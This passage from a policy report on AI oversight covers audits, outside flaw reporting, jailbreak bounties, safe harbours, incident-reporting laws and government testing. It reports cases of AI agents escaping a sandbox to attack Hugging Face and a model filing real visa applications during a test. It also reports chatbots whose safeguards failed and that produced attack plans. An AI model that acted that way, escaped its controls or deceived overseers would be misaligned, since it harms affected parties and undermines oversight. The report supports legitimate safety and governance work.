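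Financial and AI audits differ most in their standards. A financial auditor has detailed accounting rules for what the company should have done, and separate auditing rules for how to check it. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria that were detailed enough for frontier AI audits. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators, covers matters such as conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from finance that doesn't yet have a clear meaning for safeguards such as nerve-agent filters.

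Auditors also have to judge things that are harder to measure than money. The law firm Cooley points out that they must assess whether safeguards work and whether a company's judgments about catastrophic risk are sound. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know are very hard to design, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Two competent AI auditors could therefore disagree about whether a filter is good enough far more easily than two competent accountants could disagree about the size of a company's debts.

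AI auditing is still a young profession. In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* described AI assurance, the wider field that includes audits, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the British government's technology department (DSIT) identified problems with quality, skills and access to information. Illinois has left about a year and a half between the signing of its law and the first audits. That is enough time to train people in an established method, but probably too little to agree on what the method should be.

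Companies may also be less open with an AI auditor than the comparison suggests. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is normal legal advice, but a company that follows it too eagerly may write down less of what the auditor needs to see.

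### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a related kind of audit. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The platform may remove confidential material from the published report, but it must give regulators the complete version.

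The last two rules would fill gaps in the Illinois law. One would require a developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and the other would let the attorney general see whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing decision. Neither would require the state to publish anything sensitive.

The European audits have not prevented serious misuse, however. X has had to undergo them since 2023, but more than two years later Grok's account posted millions of sexualised images there. The images spread within days of a new feature's launch, so an auditor reviewing a past year could hardly have caught them in time. An earlier audit might have found that X had no reliable procedure for assessing the risks of new features. One failure doesn't show that the audits are useless, because the harms they prevented are hard to count.

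## How outside researchers, civil society and users report flaws and misuse

Auditors and evaluators usually work under a contract that gives them some access to the company, but much of the evidence in earlier sections came from people without one. AI Forensics learned what people request from image editors by putting its own editor on Hugging Face, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the number of sexualised images made with Grok from a sample of public posts. This outside work consists of four tasks that require different skills and powers.

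| Task | Who usually does it | What they can do | What usually limits them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding model flaws | Academics, independent researchers, hobbyists | Test any public model; take open-weight models apart | Bans in the terms of service; no view of a closed model's filters |
| Documenting harm | Charities, journalists, victims | Collect posts, complaints and testimony | No right to see a company's logs |
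| Pressing for change | Campaign groups, professional bodies | Publish findings, comment on draft rules, complain to regulators | No power to fine anyone or order a change |
| Representing people harmed | Lawyers, victims' charities | Bring claims and complaints for people who ask them to | Often no way to find out whose model the offender used |

One organisation may take on several of these tasks, and the tasks can conflict. If a schoolgirl's classmates have made fake nudes of her, a campaign group may want her to talk to a newspaper. Her lawyer has to do what she wants, which may be to get the pictures removed and never mention them again.

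Advocacy groups can also point to expertise that developers lack. CDT asked NIST to have developers consult independent experts when they write threat profiles, design tests and assemble red teams, because employees have a strong stake in the outcome. It wanted those experts to include social scientists, because they are better placed than engineers to find out how people typically make and spread fake nudes.

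### Reporting a flaw

Suppose a university researcher discovers an odd way of phrasing requests that makes a company's chatbot write letters in the name of a real bank. She could report it in six steps:

1. *Check the scope and the law.* Read the developer's disclosure policy, which should explain what outsiders may test and how to report it. Stay out of other people's accounts and data.
2. *Record the evidence.* Save the model version, the date, the settings and the full requests and answers. Count the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.
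3. *Tell the developer.* Do this privately, and explain what a criminal could do with the flaw.
4. *Warn other developers whose models share the flaw.* Try the phrasing on their models, if their policies allow it, and send each affected company its own report.
5. *Agree a date.* Give the developer time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it, usually 90 days.
6. *Publish.* Describe the flaw, its likely consequences and whether the fix works. Leave out the exact phrasing if it still works somewhere and could do serious harm.

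The second step takes more attempts than people might expect. For some attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, OpenAI (2026) pays a reward only if the attack works at least half the time. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts is a 70% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the true rate could be below half. Thirty-five successes in 50 attempts is much more convincing because the success rate is the same but the whole interval, 56% to 81%, is above half.

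Ordinary users and victims can do less. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that the public report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies in the supply chain. The pensioner in the fraud case can give the letter and the payment details to her bank and the police, but she doesn't know which developer to tell. A user who notices that a chatbot readily writes such letters can at least send the conversation to its developer.

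### What researchers need in return

In its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers make reporting easier in four ways:

- *A disclosure policy* that explains how to share flaws with the developer and the public, and how the developer will respond.
- *A safe harbour policy* that promises not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the disclosure policy.
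- *Access for vetted researchers*, for instance to a version of the model with fewer safeguards.
- *Bounties*, which are payments for finding flaws.

It also advised developers to set up a formal process for handling concerns from the public, employees and contractors in a timely way, but did not specify a number of days.

The case for safe harbours starts with most developers' terms of service, which forbid attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Criminals ignore this ban, but it can discourage honest researchers, whose findings would help the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

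Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two separate promises to researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue researchers under US laws on computer hacking or on getting around copyright protections. A technical safe harbour would commit it to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to offer an appeal if it suspended one by mistake.

A developer could let universities and non-profits vet people and issue traceable API keys, which would help it distinguish researchers from criminals. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of the keys it issued. A promise of legal protection for researchers would need less vetting, because it would cover only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and a fraudster could not qualify just by claiming to be a researcher.

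The evidence that fear prevents research is weaker than the evidence of suspensions. Longpre and colleagues drew it largely from informal discussions among themselves and with others in the field, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who decided not to do the research. Nobody knows how many such people there are. But a safe harbour places little burden on a developer, so justifying one doesn't require very strong evidence.

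A developer's promise can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges over good-faith security research, but a jailbreak that produces a fraudulent letter may not count as a security problem. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that other companies can adopt.

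Researchers would also benefit from a shared format for flaw reports. If the bank-letter phrasing works on six companies' models, the researcher currently has to follow six policies and may have to fill in six forms. With one standard report, she could warn all six companies at once, and each could compare her results with other people's reports.

The companies would also have to agree on how serious a flaw is. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The scale applies the idea of marginal risk to individual flaws, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated zero regardless of its other scores. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell,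 a notorious software vulnerability, would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner can.

### What leading developers promise

In early 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that none of the seven major developers they had studied offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had, however, extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, and Anthropic later started paying for certain jailbreaks.

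By 2026 the largest rewards for reporting misuse flaws concerned biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets harmful answers to a wide range of requests. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for such a jailbreak to $50,000. The companies' broader public programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks, as does the one Google launched in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

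| Programme | Pays for jailbreaks? | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, public bounty | No, but researchers can email them to the company | Covers flaws in infrastructure and code |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Yes, universal ones on biological threats | By application; confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | No | Covers hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents and ways around account bans |
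| OpenAI, biology bounty | Yes, universal ones on biological threats | By application; confidentiality agreement |
| Google, AI bounty | No, but Google encourages reports | Covers security and abuse flaws in AI products |

Anthropic also has a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model. None of these programmes clearly covers the bank-letter phrasing, though OpenAI might pay for it as a special case if the flaw led directly to harm and had a specific fix. The bounties therefore reflect the companies' concern about catastrophes and leave out much of the fraud and sexual abuse that people already suffer.

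The promises are also narrower than researchers wanted. In its May 2026 policy for the public bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against someone who has made a good-faith effort, but it reserves that judgment to itself ("in our sole determination"). Longpre and colleagues had objected to this condition in 2024. The policy contains no promise to leave the researcher's account open. The programme excludes jailbreaks, so the legal promise may not cover them.

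The confidentiality agreements make the fourth and sixth steps harder. Anthropic's public policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but participants in its model safety bounty may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on another company's model should therefore ask for consent before warning that company.

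### Testing for sexual images of children

A safe harbour can't protect a researcher who breaks the criminal law. In many countries it is illegal to make or possess a sexual image of a child, even if a model generated it and the tester only wanted to check a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues note that in some places even asking a model for such an image can be a crime.

An outsider who suspects that a model makes child sexual abuse images should report the suspicion without testing the model. Someone who comes across such an image should report its location without saving a copy as evidence. Specialist bodies can then examine it lawfully. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of few organisations licensed to search for such material online. Its analysts assess images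 and videos, classify their severity and help to get them removed. Platforms can also use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but this misses new images, and a model can produce thousands of them.

Developers have the same legal problem when they test their own safeguards. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented, or at least made such testing legally risky. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with this through a "technology testing defence". It works in three stages:

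1. Ministers draft regulations that set out the defence, and Parliament has to approve them.
2. Ministers authorise particular testers, who may have to meet conditions and pay a fee. CARE expects them to include technology companies and child protection charities.
3. An authorised tester can then check whether a model is able to make prohibited images without committing an offence. If it breaks the conditions, ministers can withdraw the authorisation, and the regulations may allow a court to fine it.

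The Act itself did not authorise anyone, so a company that started testing as soon as the Act passed would still have been at risk. Authorisation in advance is slower than an ordinary safe harbour, but it seems justified here because, if testers only had to explain themselves afterwards, an offender caught with images could claim he had been testing a model.

The United States is still debating the idea. Stanford researchers want Congress to let technology companies test their models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state lawmakers for a good-faith safe harbour, but state laws alone would not stop federal prosecutors from bringing charges. Until the law changes, companies have to follow advice like that of the Tech Coalition, an industry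 group. Its *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends imitating offenders' real methods, in several languages, but only within legal limits.

### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case and editors look for a published account to support it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another database that gathers news stories automatically. For both databases, the check mainly confirms that someone credible has described the event. Editors can't inspect a company's logs, so they often can't find out which model the offender used.

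Databases that rely on news coverage also miss harm that no journalist writes about. They will not include a schoolgirl who tells only her parents about a fake nude, or a pensioner too embarrassed to admit that she lost her savings. A single entry may represent one victim or thousands. Researchers can use the entries to see what kinds of misuse occur, but not to calculate how common each kind is.

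Developers could fill some of these gaps, because they can often identify the model and the account involved, which outsiders can't. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised them to define which misuse events they will report, put verified reports into a common format and share them with incident databases and other developers. But companies have little reason to volunteer cases that make them look careless.

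### From the IWF's evidence to a new law

A specialist body with better evidence, such as the IWF, can document misuse in detail. In March 2023 it found a guide, widely shared on dark web forums, to making child abuse images with a mainstream image model. Two months later it found instructions for training a model on a collection of existing abuse images. It also found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

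These discoveries exposed two gaps in British law. Making the images was already illegal, but possessing a model fine-tuned to make them was not. An older ban on manuals about abusing children did not cover guides to making AI images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, cites all three findings. The Act extends the ban to these guides and makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised for such images.

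The government might have acted anyway, since the police were also seeing these offences. But all the statistics on image generators in its factsheet come from the IWF, so the charity clearly supplied much of the public case for the law. In August 2026, more than three years after the IWF found the first guide, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the offence for image generators in England and Wales as not yet in force. In November Ofcom extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* says the charity's evidence shaped those rules, though this is the charity's own account.

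The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, an increase of 26,385%. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Unpaid work

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave outside researchers and the public useful work but no funding for it. Its guideline is voluntary, so anyone can decline without breaking a rule. But if developers come to rely on outside reports, a flaw may go unnoticed because no volunteer had time to look for it.

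Bounties only partly answer this objection. Suppose three people spend four weeks looking for a universal jailbreak and have a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000:

- expected reward = 0.1 × $35,000 = $3,500
- hours worked = 3 × 4 × 40 = 480
- expected pay = $3,500/480 ≈ $7.30 an hour

People may still take part in bounty programmes for the challenge or to build a reputation, although a confidentiality agreement makes building a reputation harder. Bounties pay nothing to a charity that counts fake nudes or a lawyer who helps a victim. Researcher access programmes sometimes provide free use of a model, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as underfunded and prone to favouritism. Companies often don't tell applicants that they have been rejected.

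Longer-term funding can come from companies, governments or donors. The IWF charges its member companies fees and asks the public for donations. Company fees can pay for permanent staff, but they give a charity a reason to be careful about criticising its members. A common fund like the one proposed for evaluators would have a similar problem. Safe harbours are much cheaper and would help straight away, but a researcher with legal protection still needs an income. Developers should therefore use outside reports to check their own testing, not to replace it.

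### Whether publishing flaws helps attackers

A published jailbreak can save a criminal weeks of work. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by giving a jailbreak the full score for ease of discovery once it is public. That score may be zero while a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak secret, so publication alone can raise its severity.

Supporters of disclosure reply that attackers often find flaws anyway, and that defenders can't fix what they don't know about. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do. That view comes from experience with ordinary software, but it also applies well to a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can add a filter that protects every user without waiting for anyone to install an update. If it does so within the usual 90 days, publishing the flaw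 gives attackers little help and lets other developers check their own models.

The argument for publishing is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the bank-letter phrasing would help fraudsters who run those copies, though deployers who read it could add their own filters. If a flaw lets people get help with nerve agents, one successful attacker could do enormous harm, so the researcher should tell the affected developers and the government, and publish only that the flaw exists.

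Permanent secrecy is harder to defend once a flaw is fixed. If a jailbreak no longer works on any major model, its details mainly help people who design safeguards or study why they fail. Anthropic can still refuse to let a bounty participant publish the details, and it doesn't have to show that publication would put anyone at risk.

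## What government agencies test, collect and enforce

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model may have nobody to tell except the developer and the government. Some government scientists know which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Some regulators can force a company to hand over information, but many of the agencies responsible for AI can only request it.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

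If a model gives three different answers to a question about nuclear weapon design, an outside evaluator can't tell which is right, because the correct answer is secret. A government weapons scientist can tell, but may be unable to explain the result, since confirming an answer would reveal the secret. The developer might learn only that it should block the topic.

In the United States this work falls mainly to CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the misuse guideline under its earlier name. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring some form of government review, but the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework.

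The same month, the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. The government therefore needed a developer's consent to test a model before release, but not to restrict who could use it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that much of the new federal process is also confidential. Secrecy about weapons is unavoidable, but it is harder to justify keeping secret which models the government tested and whether it asked for changes.

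The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers agreeing to give it access to their models. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of mandatory incident reporting and of a "power to stop".

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from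 August 2026. They do not give the Office access to national governments' secret knowledge about weapons, which those governments may not want to share.

A government can test a chatbot that is already on sale without the developer's agreement. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This is good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could do without them.

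### What developers have to report

Pre-release tests can't find every problem, so several governments require developers to report serious incidents. The statute text on Counsel Stack gives California's reporting deadline, the comparison by CSIS gives New York's, and the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly gives Illinois's.

| Rule | What counts | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
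| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same four | Frontier developers | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
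| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm |

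The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The four kinds are:

1. Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
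3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth can give a state early warning. The first three require actual harm, and a state would probably hear about harm on that scale anyway.

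The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first big test of these definitions. It was a case of misalignment, but the same definitions apply to misuse. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this was partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

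Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so arguably not to provoke deception. They think it is harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Their reading fits the wording better. It also shows that the law is awkward to apply, because a developer may have to investigate an incident, as it should anyway, before it knows whether it must report it.

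Even when an incident must be reported, the state may learn very little about it. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. According to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026), the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation either.

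The investigation that did take place depended on OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

Federal officials have started to ask for reports too. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process. NIST and two security agencies published practices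 for responding to incidents, but these are voluntary. Without a statute, it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

### Misuse that nobody has to report

The state laws leave large gaps when someone misuses a model through another company's product. Suppose a small firm sells a chemistry tutor built on a frontier model, and a customer uses it to make a nerve agent that kills ten people. No company would have to report anything, because ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe under these laws, nobody stole the weights, and the model did what its user asked.

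If the attack seriously injures 60 people, the developer of the underlying model has to report it, but only after finding out. Suppose the attack happens on 1 March and the firm discovers the customer's conversations on 3 March. The firm has no duty to tell the developer or the state. If the developer learns the facts from the police on 20 March, its report is due by 23 March in Illinois and by 4 April in California. The state could lose more than two weeks in which it might have looked for other customers asking the same questions.

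The firm could volunteer a report. On its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites the public as well as developers to report incidents through California's portal. Illinois will have a similar channel, but its officials must review only the developers' reports and "may" review the public's.

Under the Illinois definition, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An extortionist who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network could therefore cause $2 billion in damage without anyone having to report it. Lawmakers evidently had models acting outside human control in mind, but the wording excludes attacks that people direct, which are a large part of misuse.

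The pensioner's lost savings and the schoolgirl's fake nudes fall far below the harm thresholds in all three state laws. EU rules set a lower threshold, and a single death can count. But the duty falls on providers of models with systemic risk, not on firms that build products on them. EU law also has incident rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, but most chatbots and image editors are not high-risk.

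Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change the government's understanding of the risk. An unexpected capability in biology or a failed safeguard could then be reportable before anyone was hurt. Developers could reasonably object that agencies would receive too many trivial reports to handle, so companies should be allowed to group less urgent events into periodic summaries, with the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines kept for emergencies. This wider duty would still miss the chemistry tutor unless it also covered the firm that can see the conversations.

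### How far California can check what companies claim

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three laws. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry it out. The title refers to the idea behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their models, and government bodies then verify what the companies say.

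The second half requires officials to decide questions that the statute leaves open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California also needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

So far the state has built the reporting portal. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Outsiders can't easily tell how many reports have arrived, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is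 actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had read the published documents, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required, given that the model had reached the framework's "high" cybersecurity level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so someone in government had to be able to judge a technical argument about one company's wording.

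The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and that criticism still looks right.

Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It asks for recommendations on placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs, having them check the documents that developers file, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. It also brings forward the state's deadlines for setting criteria for verification organisations, now due by May 2027, and for creating an auditor registry, now due by December 2027. Both should therefore exist before the first Illinois audits are due.

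The resulting report appeared two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
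- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of this is law yet. The shutdown power is a reversal, because Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 and CSIS found as late as June 2026 that the idea had lost support. A shutdown would work on models running on a developer's servers, but not on downloaded copies.

Baseline standards would also need people who can apply them. Illinois will charge large frontier developers for administering its act, which partly addresses the cost. Money may not be enough, though, because states, developers and research groups are competing for the same few specialists. One of the Carnegie study's authors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

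### Prosecution and defences outside the model

Regulating developers doesn't directly address people who misuse models. They have usually broken an older law against fraud, hacking or weapons, so prosecutors need evidence more often than a new offence. Investigators may find a suspect's requests in a deployer's logs, but if the suspect ran a downloaded model at home, there may be no record outside that machine. In the September order, Newsom referred to several apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. If a company keeps no record of such conversations, investigators may never learn how far an attempt got.

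Fake nudes are an exception, because older laws often did not cover them. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps the schoolgirl far more than any law about frontier models would, and she doesn't need to know which model her classmates used.

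Governments can also make the next step harder for someone who has got help from a model. A person with instructions for making a virus may still have to order synthetic DNA. The company that makes the DNA can compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well against people who got their instructions from a textbook or from a model whose weights are public.

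Enough suppliers have to screen their orders, because if only four out of five do, a careful buyer can go to the fifth. A buyer could also split one dangerous sequence into ten harmless-looking pieces and order them from several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. Only a government can require every supplier in a country to screen. The US government's 2024 framework was weaker. It required buyers with federal research money to use suppliers that screened, which does little about buyers who pay privately. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

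To counter cyberattacks, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure and a common format for alerts about hostile agents. A criminal would leave the identifier off, but a power company could refuse connections from agents without one.

IAPS also wants a federal plan for giving defenders access to capable models. Hugging Face had reported that safeguards and restrictions on leading proprietary models hampered its response to the attack. A filter that can't tell an attacker's question from a defender's may leave the defender worse off, especially if the attacker is using a model without filters. Government could help by vetting hospitals and utilities for wider access, since a developer would struggle to vet thousands of organisations on its own.

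### Who would hold the duties after federal preemption

All the reporting duties in the American part of the table come from states, and the Trump administration wants Congress to preempt them, which means passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. CSIS describes the steps so far. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, Trump created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

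When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing something similar but had been "unwilling", according to the Springfield Business Journal. Ro Khanna, a congressman from California who opposed that state's first bill in 2024, still thinks it is better to regulate at the federal level.

The effect of preemption depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress put nothing in their place, frontier developers would no longer have a general statutory duty in the United States to report safety incidents, and Illinois could no longer require audits. Little would change for fine-tuners and deployers, because the frontier laws impose no duties on them. But if Congress worded the ban broadly enough to cover state laws on deepfakes or fraud, it could free deployers from duties that protect people like the schoolgirl and the pensioner.

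If Congress copied SB 53, developers would keep most of their duties, but the verification problem would become national. Illinois would lose the most because its audits go further than anything in California's law. The conflict would disappear if the federal rule were strict enough for Illinois to accept in place of its own.

The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't cope with fifty different laws, is fairly weak for incident reporting at present. Three states use the same definition, and a developer that prepares a report within 72 hours for Illinois can send it to California well before its 15-day deadline. The argument would become stronger if Michigan and Massachusetts, which are considering their own bills, chose different definitions.

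A better argument for a federal role is that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with threats to national security, as Arnold and Llerena note. That is a reason to pass state reports on to federal experts, which Illinois allows for incident reports. It doesn't follow that states should stop collecting them, at least until a federal agency has a legal right to receive the same information.

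### Conflicting aims

Another problem with giving the work to federal agencies is that some of them also promote or buy AI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has directed it towards the potential of commercial AI. The Department of War, whose under secretary is designing the federal incident process, is a large buyer of AI. An official who depends on a model may be slow to publicise its flaws or use an incident report to bargain over the price.

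States have the same conflict. Newsom opens his September order on AI safety by praising California's economy and says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are Californian. The state also buys AI products.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that only government has the threat intelligence. Its agencies may know that a particular group is trying to grow a pathogen and has failed at one step, so testers know exactly what to ask the model. This argument is convincing for nuclear and biological weapons but much less so for fraud and fake nudes, because banks and victims' charities often know more about those than the intelligence services do.

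It also doesn't justify letting an office that promotes AI decide what happens to the results. The United States has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave reactor regulation to a new commission.

A new AI regulator would need scientists with security clearances, who are scarce. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Until it does, a cheaper safeguard would be to leave the testing where these scientists already work and have the GAO inspect a sample of the classified results. The GAO already has staff with clearances, and it could tell the public whether officials acted on the findings without revealing any test questions.

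## How information is meant to pass along the supply chain

A company may never receive the information it needs about another company's model, even though most of that information isn't classified. In the fraud case, the large company, the two fine-tuners and the bank each had information that the others could have used.

The initial developer has to pass information to the firms that modify and deploy the model, those firms and their users have to pass information back, and developers, platforms and authorities have to share it with one another. The table combines the advice in NIST's second draft with EU law and current practice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute named few triggers for sharing information, so most of those in the table are based on when the recipient could still act on it.

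| Item | Sender | Receiver | Trigger | Secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Down:* test results and known limits | Initial developer | Fine-tuners, deployers, the public | Each major version | Public, except details that would help attackers |
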